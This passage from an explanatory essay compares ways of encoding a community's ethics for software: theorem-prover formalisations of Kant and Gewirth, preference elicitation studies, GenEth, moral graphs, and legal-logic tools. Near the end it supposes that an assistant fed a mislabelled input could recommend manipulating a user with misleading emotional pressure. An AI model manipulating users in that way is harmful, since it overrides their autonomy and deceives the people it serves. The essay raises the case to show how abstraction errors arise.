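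Singh then tried the system on two old objections to Kant. One is that his ban on lying would also forbid jokes. Korsgaard answers that a lie succeeds only if somebody believes it, whereas a joke can amuse people who don't believe it. Singh encoded this difference, together with the assumption that if everyone lies about something, nobody will believe it. Isabelle proved that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible.

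The other objection concerns a murderer who comes to the door and asks where the intended victim is. Korsgaard defends lying to a murderer who hides their intentions, because this is lying to a liar. Isabelle proved that this lie is permissible, but Singh notes in the code that the proof doesn't use the assumptions about belief taken from Korsgaard, so it doesn't reproduce Korsgaard's argument.

### A misplaced "not"

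The proof about lying has a more serious problem, which starts with the definition of a well-formed maxim. As printed, it requires the following in every world:

> ¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A)

In classical logic, "not (C → G)" is true only when C is true and G is false. A maxim is therefore well-formed only if, in every world, its circumstances hold, the person does not act and the goal is not achieved. This person therefore does not will the maxim, so "everyone wills it" is false. That makes "if everyone wills it, it is not effective" true, because any conditional with a false first half is true. So every well-formed maxim counts as not universalisable, and the axiom prohibits them all, whether the act is lying or helping a neighbour with their shopping.

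The printed proofs fit this reading. The proof that lying is prohibited cites neither the definition of a lie nor the assumption about trust. If the axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim, a proof that a well-formed joke is permissible can succeed only because its assumptions contradict each other.

Singh presumably meant that the circumstances must not guarantee the act or the goal, so in at least one world the circumstances hold but the act or goal is missing. Expressing this requires putting the "not" outside "in every world". Someone would then have to check again whether the revised axiom is consistent and what it proves about lies.

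### Singh's eight tests

Singh judged faithfulness with eight tests, drawn from moral intuition and the Kantian literature:

1. The formula adds something that the underlying deontic logic lacks.
2. What is obligatory for one person is obligatory for everyone.
3. Obligations never contradict each other.
4. A duty to do both A and B is the same as a duty to do A and a duty to do B.
5. The encoding prohibits acts that not everyone could perform.
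6. It judges maxims, not bare acts.
7. It can prohibit acts that depend on a convention, such as false promises.
8. It can prohibit natural acts, such as killing.

The deontic logic on its own passed none of the eight tests. An earlier formalisation, which Moshe Kroy published in 1976 and Singh put into Isabelle, passed the first two, and Singh's own formalisation passed all eight.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. Singh used the tests while developing the encoding and so could improve it in response, which was not possible with Kroy's. Three of the tests (5, 7 and 8) also check only whether the encoding prohibits something it should, and an axiom that prohibits every well-formed maxim can pass those easily. None of the eight checks whether the encoding permits an innocent act, and one such test might have revealed the problem with the definition.

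Even with a corrected definition, the answer would depend on how someone words the maxim. In one of Singh's examples, someone resolves to lie for money whenever their own name is John Doe. This passes Kant's test, because few people are called John Doe. Critics have also objected that the test rejects "when I am a man, I will marry a man", since humanity would die out if all men did this. Kantians reply that the real maxim is "when I love a man, I will marry him", which passes. Isabelle can't be used to decide which wording is right. Singh accepts that deciding which circumstances matter is an unsolved problem that requires knowledge of the society concerned.

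### Gewirth's missing premises

Gewirth tried to derive human rights from the fact that people act. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* summarises the argument, all agents want their actions to succeed, and success generally requires freedom and well-being, so every agent must claim a right to these. Because agents claim this right simply as agents, they must grant it to all other agents. Gewirth called the conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency and thought nobody could deny it without contradicting themselves.

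Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, encoded Gewirth's argument in Isabelle but did not try to show that his ethics is right. They also built on Carmo and Jones's logic, but had to add a way to represent the first person, because Gewirth argues from each agent's own point of view and still calls the conclusion necessary. For this they used the philosopher David Kaplan's logic of words such as "I" and "here". In that logic, "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, even though the speaker could have been somewhere else. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller treat most of Gewirth's premises as true in this way, whoever the speaker is.

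Their annotated code, the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory GewirthArgument*, shows which premises they added to make the argument valid:

| Premise | Origin |
|---|---|
| If you act for a purpose, it is good in your eyes | Gewirth |
| If a purpose is good in your eyes, so is whatever you need for it | Gewirth |
| You need freedom and well-being for any purpose | Gewirth |
| If you are an agent, you are one from every point of view | Added |
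| If something is good in your eyes by necessity, and it is possible, it ought to be so | Added |
| If something ought to be so, it ought to be possible | Added |
| Somebody interferes with a thing exactly when it is not possible | Added |
| You could have freedom and well-being, and you could lack them | Added |

With these in place, Isabelle checks the whole proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop. The model finder Nitpick confirmed that the premises are consistent. In the theorem that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) presented in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, each agent claims the right only for itself. In April 2019 they added a stronger version in which each agent grants the right to every other agent, which is what makes the principle a moral one. The added premise about agency helps to prove this version, because it means that if Asha considers herself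 an agent, Ben has to accept that she is one.

Some of the problems that the software revealed in Gewirth's argument were minor, though Benzmüller and colleagues describe them all that way. For example, the premise that what ought to be so ought to be possible is close to a passage in Gewirth's own book. But the premise about necessary goods matters a great deal, because it introduces "ought" into the argument. Gewirth's three premises concern what agents value and need, and no duty follows from them alone. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller chose the weakest version of the missing premise they could find, which applies only to goods that an agent values by necessity. A reader who doubts that one person's need can create a duty for others can now identify the premise to reject.

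The premise about interference is doubtful for a different reason. It says that someone's freedom and well-being are possible if and only if nobody interferes with them, so whenever someone's well-being is impossible, somebody must be interfering with it. Taken literally, this means that someone is responsible for every incurable illness. The proof needs this equivalence because it replaces "my freedom and well-being are possible" with "nobody interferes with them" inside an obligation. Gewirth could probably accept the conclusion and still object to this step.

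Fuenmayor and Benzmüller judged their encoding by whether it was consistent, whether the expected theorems followed from it, and whether its steps matched those of Gewirth's written argument. Anyone can repeat the first two checks, since the Archive of Formal Proofs referees its entries and keeps testing them on new versions of Isabelle, but the third requires someone who knows Gewirth's book.

### Three theories and one operation

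The Formal Ethics Seed Ontology covers far more ground in much less detail. Zarathustra Goertzel, Adam Pease and Josef Urban proposed it at a 2022 conference on AI and theorem proving, according to Pease's list of publications. It is meant to define deontology (ethics based on duties), utilitarianism and virtue ethics inside SUMO, a large general ontology.

Its worked example comes from a standard puzzle, in which a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for their organs. The developer zariuq (2022), in *Formalization of Ethical Theory*, reduces this to one dying patient and one healthy one, and gives a rule for each theory:

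- For deontology, the surgery happens if there is informed consent.
- For virtue ethics, it happens if there is consent and the surgeon is practically wise.
- For utilitarianism, it happens if and only if utility is greater afterwards than before.

In each case, a theorem prover then derives that the surgeon operates. This is a prediction, but the intended conclusion was a moral judgement, that the surgeon is *permitted* to operate. SUMO can express permission, but the prover's input format did not handle it well.

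The smaller scenario also loses most of the original conflict. Utilitarianism seems to recommend killing the healthy patient to save five people, but killing that patient to save one person saves no lives overall. The developer had planned to add that people have two kidneys, so that the donor could survive, but ran out of time. The developer calls the example "overly simplified" in a later description of the project, the Formal Ethics Seed Ontology's *Formalization of Ethical Theory*.

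The attempt did lead to a useful idea. After a first draft of the definitions, zariuq concluded that they would be clearer if they started from the "choice point", where an agent has several options, because people usually judge an act against its alternatives. Formal Raising also starts from a list of options. But these three rules are harder to check for faithfulness than the other encodings. Virtue ethics is a family of theories with no single founding text, so there is no passage to check "consent and a wise surgeon" against.

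### Written traditions and living communities

Working from texts helped these encoders in several ways. Ciabattoni and colleagues could trace each axiom about obligation to a passage and compare their result with Prabhākara's. Singh had Korsgaard's published answers on lies and jokes, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had an argument that Gewirth had already set out in steps. Critics can check any of these encodings against the same texts and identify the lines it gets wrong.

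The Mīmāṃsā texts helped most, because they contain rules of interpretation. When two commands seemed to conflict, the researchers could look up how the tradition reasons about conflicts. The cooperative has four beliefs, about food, work, promises and privacy, but no rules for reading them together. A volunteer who encoded them would have to invent those rules, and if the result was wrong, the members would have no text to cite against it. The Mīmāṃsā researchers could also treat a contradiction as a sign of bad encoding, but the volunteer couldn't, because the members may hold conflicting views.

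Living people can check an encoding of their own ethics. The cooperative's members could look at a result and reject it, but nobody can ask Prabhākara whether the eight-state model captures what he meant, or ask Kant whether Korsgaard or one of her rivals interprets him correctly. The members might also change their minds on seeing the result, and then the encoding would have changed the beliefs it was supposed to record.

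In all these cases, scholars or software developers did the encoding. WWTF, a Viennese research funder, classified the Mīmāṃsā logic project as 55% mathematical logic, 40% Indology and 5% AI. Such projects show that trained people can formalise parts of a written ethics, but not that a community could formalise its own.

The work also required a rare combination of skills. Ciabattoni and colleagues note that few Mīmāṃsā scholars have training in formal logic, while logicians can't read the untranslated texts, so each side had to rely on the other. A cooperative that hired a programmer would be in a similar position, and Singh's definition of a well-formed maxim shows the risk. Put in English, it requires that the circumstances not contain the act or the goal. A Kant scholar could approve that wording without noticing that the formula means something else. A logician could check that the formula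 was consistent and still not know that Kant never meant to forbid helping a neighbour.

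## How does writing rules compare with inferring them from people's choices?

The food cooperative has no founding texts and probably no logician, but its members can say who they think should get a parcel. In preference elicitation, a researcher collects such judgments by showing people pairs of cases and asking which they would choose, then fits a model that predicts their choices, so nobody has to write a rule.

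### From choices to scores

A common model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives every case a score. The chance that someone chooses case A over case B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

> ln(P(A) / P(B)) = score of A − score of B

Here P(A) and P(B) are the chances of choosing A and B, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose members answer many questions that ask them to choose between a hungry person and someone who worked, and they favor need over work 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1, so need scores ln 3, or about 1.10, more than work. Equal scores would mean an even split, and a difference of 2.20 would mean they favor need 90% of the time.

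The model also predicts answers to questions nobody has asked. If members choose work over length of membership 75% of the time, it adds the two differences and predicts they will choose need over length of membership 90% of the time.

But the pooled 75% could mean that three quarters of the members always put need first and the other quarter lose every time, or that every member finds the question close and picks need three times out of four. The prediction about length of membership can go wrong for the same reason. If every member has a fixed order of priorities, the true figure could be anything from 50% to 100%.

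A researcher can avoid this by fitting a separate model to each member. But if a member chooses need every time, the answers put no upper limit on need's score. The researcher then has to vary the amounts until the member's choice changes, for example by asking the member to choose between a slightly hungry person and someone who worked forty hours. Choices between closely matched options reveal the most about how a member trades one thing against another.

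### Do people give the same answer twice?

People's answers are also least steady on close calls. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of fictional kidney patients and asked who should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 questions, and people could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the layout changed to make them harder to recognise.

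The larger of the two studies analysed the answers of 52 people. They gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time on three easy pairs, and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial pairs. Someone who tossed a coin would score a little over 50% on this measure, so the answers to the controversial pairs were less steady than they sound. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

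Haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. On the controversial pairs, people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. The researchers also fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers and found that people were less consistent on the controversial pairs when the model gave the two patients similar scores. Some people may have been indifferent between the two patients, which is a stable view even if it leads to different answers on different days.

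Asking each person the same question more than once helps show whether a split comes from indecision or disagreement. In one controversial pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. People chose A in 53% of all answers. If everyone had been wavering, each person would have given their more frequent answer only about 60% of the time. They gave it 86% of the time, so most of the split came from people who consistently preferred different patients.

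Boerstler and colleagues then trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of the pairs, only slightly more often than models of different people, which agreed on 73%. However, models trained on the answers of an imaginary person who always followed the same list of priorities agreed on only 89%. Fitting a model to so few answers could therefore account for more than half of the disagreement between a person's sessions.

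A program can ask fewer questions by using earlier answers to choose the next question, a technique called active learning. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) finds that the technique's value depends on the model's assumptions and on how much people's answers vary. A program that focuses on close calls will collect the answers that people are most likely to change.

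### The reasons behind a choice

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation, using two of the same controversial pairs. For the pair described above, 12 of the 20 chose patient A. One did so because A had a dependent, and another because A had waited longer. A model given only the choice can't distinguish these reasons, though they would lead to different answers about a patient who had a dependent but had only just joined the list.

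Two people can give the same weight to the same fact for different reasons. Some interviewees counted smoking or drinking against a patient because it suggested the patient would not look after the new kidney. Others thought patients should answer for what they had done. The two groups might well disagree about someone who had stopped drinking years ago.

Half of the interviewees used cut-offs or other patterns that a simple weighted sum misses. One treated having two dependents the same as having one, because a child's loss of a parent was already so terrible. Two others counted children only if they were young, so the importance of having children depended on their age. A researcher can add such patterns to a model, but has to know about them first. Written rules express these patterns easily, but Keswani and colleagues warn that covering every situation might take an unmanageable number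 of rules, and that each person would need different ones.

Many interviewees said that weighing features and adding up the results best described how they decided. When researchers asked for the weights, however, the interviewees could say which features mattered more but not by how much. This is a good argument for inferring weights instead of asking people to write them down. Numbers that researchers choose by hand can also do badly. In *ME*, reward functions based on mathematical models of ethics were more consistent and performed better than ones the researchers set by hand, but that comparison doesn't show whether either set of numbers matched a community's values.

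Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds as they talked. One had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, but then used them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Six were unsure of some judgements, and some wanted more information about the patients. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common any of this is, but they show that explaining a choice can change it, and a survey that records only choices leaves out the explanation.

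### WeBuildAI: the same people try both

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) make the most direct comparison in *WeBuildAI*, for which they worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh. Its staff decide which organisation should receive each donation of surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers deliver it. The staff wanted to spread donations more evenly, since 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of them, but sending food to needier places could mean longer drives.

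The study began with 23 participants: three staff, six donors, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and eight people from recipient organisations. The people who ate the food did not take part, so staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests. Participants built two models of their own views and then judged them:

1. They answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in features such as travel time, poverty rate, size and time since the last donation. A program inferred weights from the answers, using a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model.
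2. They wrote their own scoring rules by assigning points to each feature, tried the rules on a few pairs and adjusted them. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain the learned model.
3. They answered 50 new questions. The researchers showed them graphs of both models, labelled only X and Y, and went through every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Participants then chose the model that best represented their thinking.

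Of the 15 people who completed all the steps, ten chose the learned model and five chose the rules they had written. Lee and colleagues give accuracy figures for 14 of the 15. On average, the learned models predicted 83% of the new answers and the written rules 78%. The learned model did better for ten people, the written rules did better for three, and the two tied for one. For one volunteer, the learned model got only 56% right, little better than chance, while the written rules got 80%.

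These figures probably overstate how well the learned models perform. The test questions had the same form as the questions the models had trained on. For many participants, the learned model was also built later than the written one, using answers they gave after writing rules had made them think. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. While writing rules, the volunteer realised that size shouldn't matter and then used the new questions to check whether that held up, so the learned model partly reflected the work of writing the rules.

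The study also tested only one kind of written rule. Both models added up points, so the result provides little evidence about rules with exceptions, like those for the care robot. The researchers tried building decision trees by hand, but these quickly became too complicated.

Participants who preferred the learned model often said that it was more up to date or weighed the features more subtly. Four of the five who preferred their own rules thought that the rules better captured what mattered to them, and that the learned model had picked up patterns they disagreed with, such as giving organisations steadily more weight as their size increased. The fifth, who worked for a recipient organisation, chose the written rules even though they predicted 76% of the answers, compared with 90% for the learned model. This participant distrusted the answers because they believed that policy should start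 from principles rather than individual cases.

That choice shows that accuracy is a limited test of faithfulness. If people think their own answers were mistaken, a model that predicts those answers well reproduces the mistakes.

The method also affected what people seemed to value. Comparing pairs felt emotional and made many participants think of real organisations, while one participant described writing rules as "robotic". One staff member gave more weight to poverty and income when writing rules, but to travel time when comparing pairs. She called the rules idealistic and chose the learned model because it reflected what mattered most in practice. A member of the cooperative could likewise write that hunger comes first but keep giving parcels to whoever is easiest to reach. The member would then have to say whether to encode the written rule or the pattern of choices.

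The researchers had the participants' models vote on each donation, and tested this method on 1,760 past donations. On a scale of inequality from 0 to 100, the program's decisions scored 42, compared with 68 for the staff's. The program also sent more food to poorer areas, and its typical trip was slightly shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. This was a simulation, so it doesn't show how drivers and recipients would have responded. Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*, still uses the project to teach Harvard students about "virtual democracy", in which models of people vote on their behalf.

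### Rules inferred from verdicts

Inferring a view from cases can produce explicit rules instead of a list of weights. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that infers such rules from ethicists' verdicts. For each case, an ethicist says which of two actions is better and scores both on the duties involved. The program subtracts one set of scores from the other and looks for the most general rule that fits every verdict.

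In one set of cases, an ethicist judges whether a car should take control from its driver. In one case, the driver is weaving between lanes with nothing ahead. Taking control scores two points better than leaving the driver alone on staying in lane, and two points worse on respecting the driver's autonomy. The ethicist says to take control. In another, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist says to leave the driver alone. From six such cases, the program produced a principle with five clauses, and satisfying any one of them makes an action preferable. One clause requires an action to do better at staying in lane, and another requires it to do better at preventing imminent harm to people.

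These two clauses can conflict. Suppose a driver crosses the line to avoid a pedestrian, and taking control would keep the car in its lane and hit the pedestrian. The lane clause makes taking control preferable, and the harm clause makes leaving the driver alone preferable, so the printed principle ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson say that six cases cannot cover everything and that more would refine the principle. Their software links each clause to the cases behind it, so a reader could trace the lane clause to the weaving driver on an empty road and add the pedestrian as a seventh case.

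GenEth also handles inconsistency differently from a Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the cooperative's members give the last parcel to Asha one week and to Ben the next, with the same scores both weeks. A Bradley-Terry model would treat this as an even split. GenEth would report a contradiction and prompt the members to say what was different. They might remember that in the second week another delivery was due the next morning, and add that as a new feature. But if they had only wavered, the prompt would pressure them to invent a difference.

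To test the principles, the researchers gave five ethicists 28 dilemmas from four areas. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the program's. About 60% of the dilemmas came from the cases the program had learned from. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time, while the other four agreed on 85% of their answers. On every dilemma, most of the five agreed with the program. They disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment. Anderson and Anderson think machines shouldn't decide matters on which ethicists genuinely disagree, so they would not want a program to settle a dispute like the cooperative's if ethicists were also divided over it.

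### Asking for values directly

A moral graph records people's stated values and their judgements about which values are wiser. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) built one in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They used a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive questions that someone might put to a chatbot, such as a request for advice about abortion.

A language model interviewed each person about what they pay attention to when they make a meaningful choice, and wrote the result on a "values card". The cards leave out considerations that are only a means to something else. When someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, for example, whether it allows an intimate conversation may be a value, but whether it is open is not. The cards can also separate values that share a name. Three cards about honesty concern different things: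 the strength of the evidence for a claim, how the listener might misunderstand, and whether the words feel true to the speaker.

People then judged which of two cards was wiser in a given context. The researchers defined a value as wiser for someone if, after learning to choose by it, they no longer need the other one, perhaps because the new value balances the old one with something else. One member of the cooperative might care whether anyone goes to bed hungry, and another whether people can rely on the cooperative's word. Both might decide that a third card, about asking those who can wait to release the cooperative from its promise, is wiser than their own. But if Ben refuses, the graph doesn't contain a trade-off that settles what the cooperative should do.

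Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if other participants had not judged their value the wisest. This is good evidence that people accepted the process, but weaker evidence that the cards described them faithfully, because people may approve of a well-written card that makes them sound more thoughtful than they are. Klingefjord and colleagues also distinguish values from norms, so a graph could miss a member's plain belief that promises are binding. They did not train a model on the graph, leaving that for later work.

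### Principles from theory, facts from surveys

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, reject deriving ethical principles from people's choices. Their main argument is that facts about what people do or prefer never imply what anyone ought to do. People also act on biases they would reject if they noticed them, and the paper cites research that found similar biases in professional ethicists, which would be a problem for GenEth too.

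One proposal is for philosophers to supply the principles and write them in a logic of necessity and possibility. Applying a principle to a plan of the form "if the facts are such-and-such, do A" produces a test proposition, a factual claim that has to be true for the plan to be ethical. People can then use observation, surveys or machine learning to find out whether the claim is true.

Suppose the cooperative plans to break a promise whenever somebody hungrier turns up. A principle about what would happen if everyone acted this way might produce the test proposition that members would still rely on promises. Members could respond to that proposition in a survey by predicting their own behaviour, but their opinion of the plan would not count.

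The argument about facts and oughts is strong if the aim is to find out what is right. It is much weaker if the aim is only to encode the members' ethics faithfully, because "the members believe that hunger comes first" is a statement of fact, and their choices can be evidence for it. Bias still matters, since people's choices may not match their beliefs. Taking the principles from philosophers avoids that problem, but then the encoding may not express the members' ethics.

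### When Ben asks why

| Method | What people are asked | What is easily lost | What happens in a new kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | What should happen, and when | Whatever they didn't think of | The rules apply as written, even if the result is absurd |
| Comparing pairs | Which case they would choose | Their reasons | The model uses the old features and ignores any others |
| GenEth | Which action is better, and how it scores on each duty | How sure they are | Clauses may support both sides |
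| Moral graph | What they pay attention to, and which value is wiser | Norms, and the size of trade-offs | A language model would have to judge which values apply |
| Principles and surveys | Questions of fact | Their own principles | The principle produces a new factual question |

The methods also differ in what someone can do about a decision they think is wrong. Suppose Asha gets the parcel and Ben asks why. If the members wrote a rule that puts hunger first, he can ask them to change that rule. If a program learned weights from their choices, it can show him that hunger outweighed the promise, but he has no single choice to dispute, because all the choices together shaped the weights. The graphs in *WeBuildAI* show that people can still find fault with learned weights when the model is simple, but the participants were checking models of their own views. Ben would have to persuade other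 people that a model misrepresents theirs.

With GenEth, Ben could look up the cases behind the clause that went against him. He might argue that his case is different, because the earlier promise was a casual remark, while the cooperative made its promise to him to correct a mistake.

A moral graph could show Ben which value others judged wiser in a particular context. *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a forum post by one of the researchers, presents this as an advantage over methods that infer people's values from their behaviour, because an auditor can trace unwanted behaviour to a particular context. One reader replied that much of the success comes from the language model that turns the values into actions, and described a boundary between "legible human deliberation, and illegible LLM common sense". Ben could read the card about hunger and still not know why the model gave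 hunger more weight than his promise.

Under Kim and colleagues' approach, he could challenge the facts. If a new survey showed that members would stop relying on the cooperative's promises, the plan to break those promises would fail its test. But he could not refute the principle by showing that every member rejects it, because the principle does not depend on their agreement.

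## Why do encodings depart from what people believe?

The food cooperative's members could agree on a rule, write it down carefully, and still find that the program gives answers none of them accept. Sometimes the cause is a slip, like the misplaced "not" in the Kantian encoding, but there are other causes that proofreading would not catch.

### Words without sharp edges

Suppose the members agree that hungry people come first, and a volunteer defines "hungry" as not having eaten a full meal for 24 hours. Then a member who is fasting for religious reasons arrives, and so does another who had lunch but has no food at home for the next three days. The volunteer can add a clause for each, but someone will then have to define "fasting" and "no food at home".

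The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called this feature of language open texture. He thought that general words have a core of settled meaning, where officials simply apply the rule, and a "penumbra" around it, where they have to use discretion. In his example, a rule forbidding vehicles in a park clearly excludes cars, but it is less clear whether it excludes roller skates or an ambulance. Caputo (2024) points out in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* that a legal code that tried to answer every such question could grow forever, because each new definition needs its own definitions and exceptions.

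In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) recounts that Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, went further than Hart and held that a rule's wording can never settle a case by itself. A military truck that someone wants to mount in the park as a war memorial is plainly a vehicle, but the rule against vehicles was hardly meant to keep it out. If Fuller is right, even easy cases depend on knowing a rule's purpose. Encodings often leave that purpose out, as the curtain rule left out dignity.

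An encoder can at least mark a vague word as vague. *XAI-LAW* (2026) describes a tool for applying the legal distinction between robbery and snatch theft, which depends on how closely the stolen object was attached to the victim's body. Nobody can measure this objectively, so the tool uses a range of levels and works out a result for each. If a photograph later shows a gap between the victim's handbag and waist, the user can exclude the levels that don't fit. The cooperative could likewise run its program with a strict and a loose definition of "hungry", and ask the members only when the results differ.

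This won't help if the members want the word to stay vague. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that terms such as "reasonable" and "good faith" are hard to formalise because lawmakers intend them to leave room for context. If the members left "hungry" undefined so that whoever is on duty could be kind, any precise definition would misrepresent what they intended.

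### Exceptions nobody mentioned

People need to understand the intention behind a rule as well as its text. Seo and Thorson illustrate this in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs* (2022) with a story about the writer Jean Kerr, who prepared her young sons for a dinner party by telling them not to enter the living room, use the guest towels or leave their bicycles on the front steps. She didn't mention the daisies on the dining table, and the boys ate them. Similarly, the cooperative's encoded rules could send a parcel full of peanut butter to the hungriest member, who has a peanut allergy. Nobody thought to write an exception because no member would hand over that parcel.

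Wolfram's argument from computational irreducibility is already a reason to expect such surprises. Seo and Thorson add a case where the right exception was hard to imagine beforehand. In September 1983, Soviet computers reported that the United States had launched missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had orders to report any apparent launch to his superiors, but he suspected a malfunction and reported that instead. Seo and Thorson accept that some set of rules could reproduce Petrov's decision, but they doubt that a programmer would have known which rules to write.

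One reply is that moral rules were never meant to be complete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the philosopher Richard Holton reads "lying is wrong" as "if an act is a lie, and that's it, the act is wrong". "That's it" means that no other principle overrides this one, given the facts. Mark Lance and Margaret Little suggest instead that such rules hold under normal conditions, which exclude, for example, a game where deceiving other players is part of the fun.

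This is probably close to what the cooperative's members mean by "hungry people come first". But a program can't apply "that's it" unless someone has specified which other principles might matter. A ranking of norms, as in Formal Raising, partly solves this problem. If safety ranked above hunger, the program would withhold the peanut butter without needing a written exception, but only if someone had included safety and recorded the allergy.

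### Words that describe and judge

Suppose the members also agree that nobody greedy should get the last parcel, and the encoder defines "greedy" as having taken more than two parcels that week. Under that definition, a member who took a third parcel for a sick neighbour is greedy, but a member who took one parcel and sold it is not.

Philosophers call words like "greedy", "cruel" and "generous" thick, because they both describe and judge an act. John McDowell argued that this makes them hard to learn from outside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the example of an outsider who doesn't understand a community's sexual morality but tries to predict what its members will call "chaste". If a neutral description determined where the word applied, the outsider could learn it and predict as well as the members. McDowell thought this was impossible, because the things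 the members call chaste resemble each other only from their moral point of view. A program that counts parcels is in the outsider's position, because it has only a neutral description to apply.

R.M. Hare disagreed, holding that an outsider could notice similarities between old cases and new ones. The description that matches the word might still not be part of its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* compares this possibility to water being H2O, which people had to discover and could not have worked out from the word. Someone who studied hundreds of the members' verdicts might similarly discover what they count as greedy.

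Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka offer another way to separate description from judgement. On their analysis, calling a distribution "just" means that it is good and that it has certain unspecified properties that make any distribution with them good. This may be sound philosophy, but it doesn't identify those properties, and an encoder needs them. So even if "greedy" can in principle be divided into a description and a judgement, the volunteer may be unable to write the description. It is safer to keep `greedy` as an undefined term and ask a member to decide each time whether it applies.

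### Reasons that change sides

At the cooperative, the fact that someone worked normally counts in favour of giving them food. But if Ben came in with a stomach bug after the others had asked him to stay at home, and spent the morning packing vegetables, the fact that he worked counts against him.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks that reasons in general behave like this. The fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it on one occasion, a reason against it on another, and no reason on a third. Dancy's view, moral particularism, is that moral judgement doesn't depend on principles. It obviously threatens models that give each feature a fixed weight, since they would give Ben's morning of packing the same credit as any other shift.

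Defenders of principles answer that the effects of context may follow a pattern. If illness is one of a limited number of things that can turn work into a reason against someone, a rule can include it. The philosophers McKeever and Ridge argue that such a pattern must exist, because otherwise nobody could reliably judge new cases. Their critics reply that moral wisdom may be a skill that, like other skills, sometimes fails in completely new situations.

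Logic can represent some of this variation. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes two kinds of theory that John Horty developed, one with fixed priorities between rules and one in which further reasons set the priorities. In the second kind, a promise could outrank hunger when another delivery is due in an hour but not when the next one is a week away, though somebody still has to think of the delivery and write the rule about it.

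Particularism is also a theory about what is right, and a community may not share it. If the members believe that work always counts in a person's favour, a fixed weight represents their belief accurately, even if Dancy is right and they are mistaken. A fixed weight misrepresents them when their own judgements vary with context, as in the kidney interviews, where some people counted a patient's children only if the children were young.

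### Repairing a contradiction

The members' beliefs about hunger and promises conflict over the last parcel. An encoder can restrict either rule or rank one above the other. Consistency requires some change but doesn't determine which, and with each choice the encoder attributes a different belief to the members.

Storing past decisions instead of rules doesn't avoid the problem, because decisions can conflict too. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) resolves such conflicts by ranking legal cases, for example by the rank of the court and the date. The cooperative has no courts, so its latest decision would take precedence. If the members put hunger before a promise in March and did the reverse in April, the program would follow the April decision, even if nobody thinks it was wiser.

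A program can also leave the contradiction in place. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) describes Catala, a programming language for statutes in which each rule has a default and a list of exceptions. If one exception applies, the program uses it. If two or more apply, it reports a conflict, and if neither the rule nor any exception applies, it reports a gap. Writing the law in Catala has helped expose a bug in the software that calculates French family benefits.

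The cooperative might make "first in the queue" its default, with one exception for hunger and another for promises. For Asha and Ben, the program would then report a conflict, which accurately reflects what the members believe. Somebody must still decide who gets the parcel. If the members decide themselves, they may well change their ethics, but they will know they have done so, as they would not after a silent correction.

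### What the program has to be told

The examples so far involve faulty rules, but an encoding can also go wrong when its rules are exactly what the members want. Drechsler and Plump give the example of an assistant that recommends a course of action to a user. It can use misleading emotional pressure, or it can present the facts, make a recommendation and leave the decision to the user. Formal Raising picks the second option because the first violates autonomy (priority 70) and non-manipulation (priority 60).

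Nothing in the program distinguishes manipulation from honest persuasion, so if its input wrongly describes the emotional pressure as "not manipulation", it will reason correctly from that error and may recommend manipulating the user. Drechsler and Plump compare this to checking a computer chip, where a proof applies only to the design that engineers have modelled. Their printed code has six yes-or-no fields for describing an action, and none of them is for manipulation.

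This abstraction problem can decide the whole case at the cooperative. Suppose a volunteer asks Ben to give up his parcel, telling him truthfully that someone else will go to bed hungry, and he agrees. His agreement releases the cooperative from its promise if the request was fair, but it may not count if he was manipulated. Whoever encodes the case has to label the request as fair or manipulative before the program runs, and that label settles the dispute.

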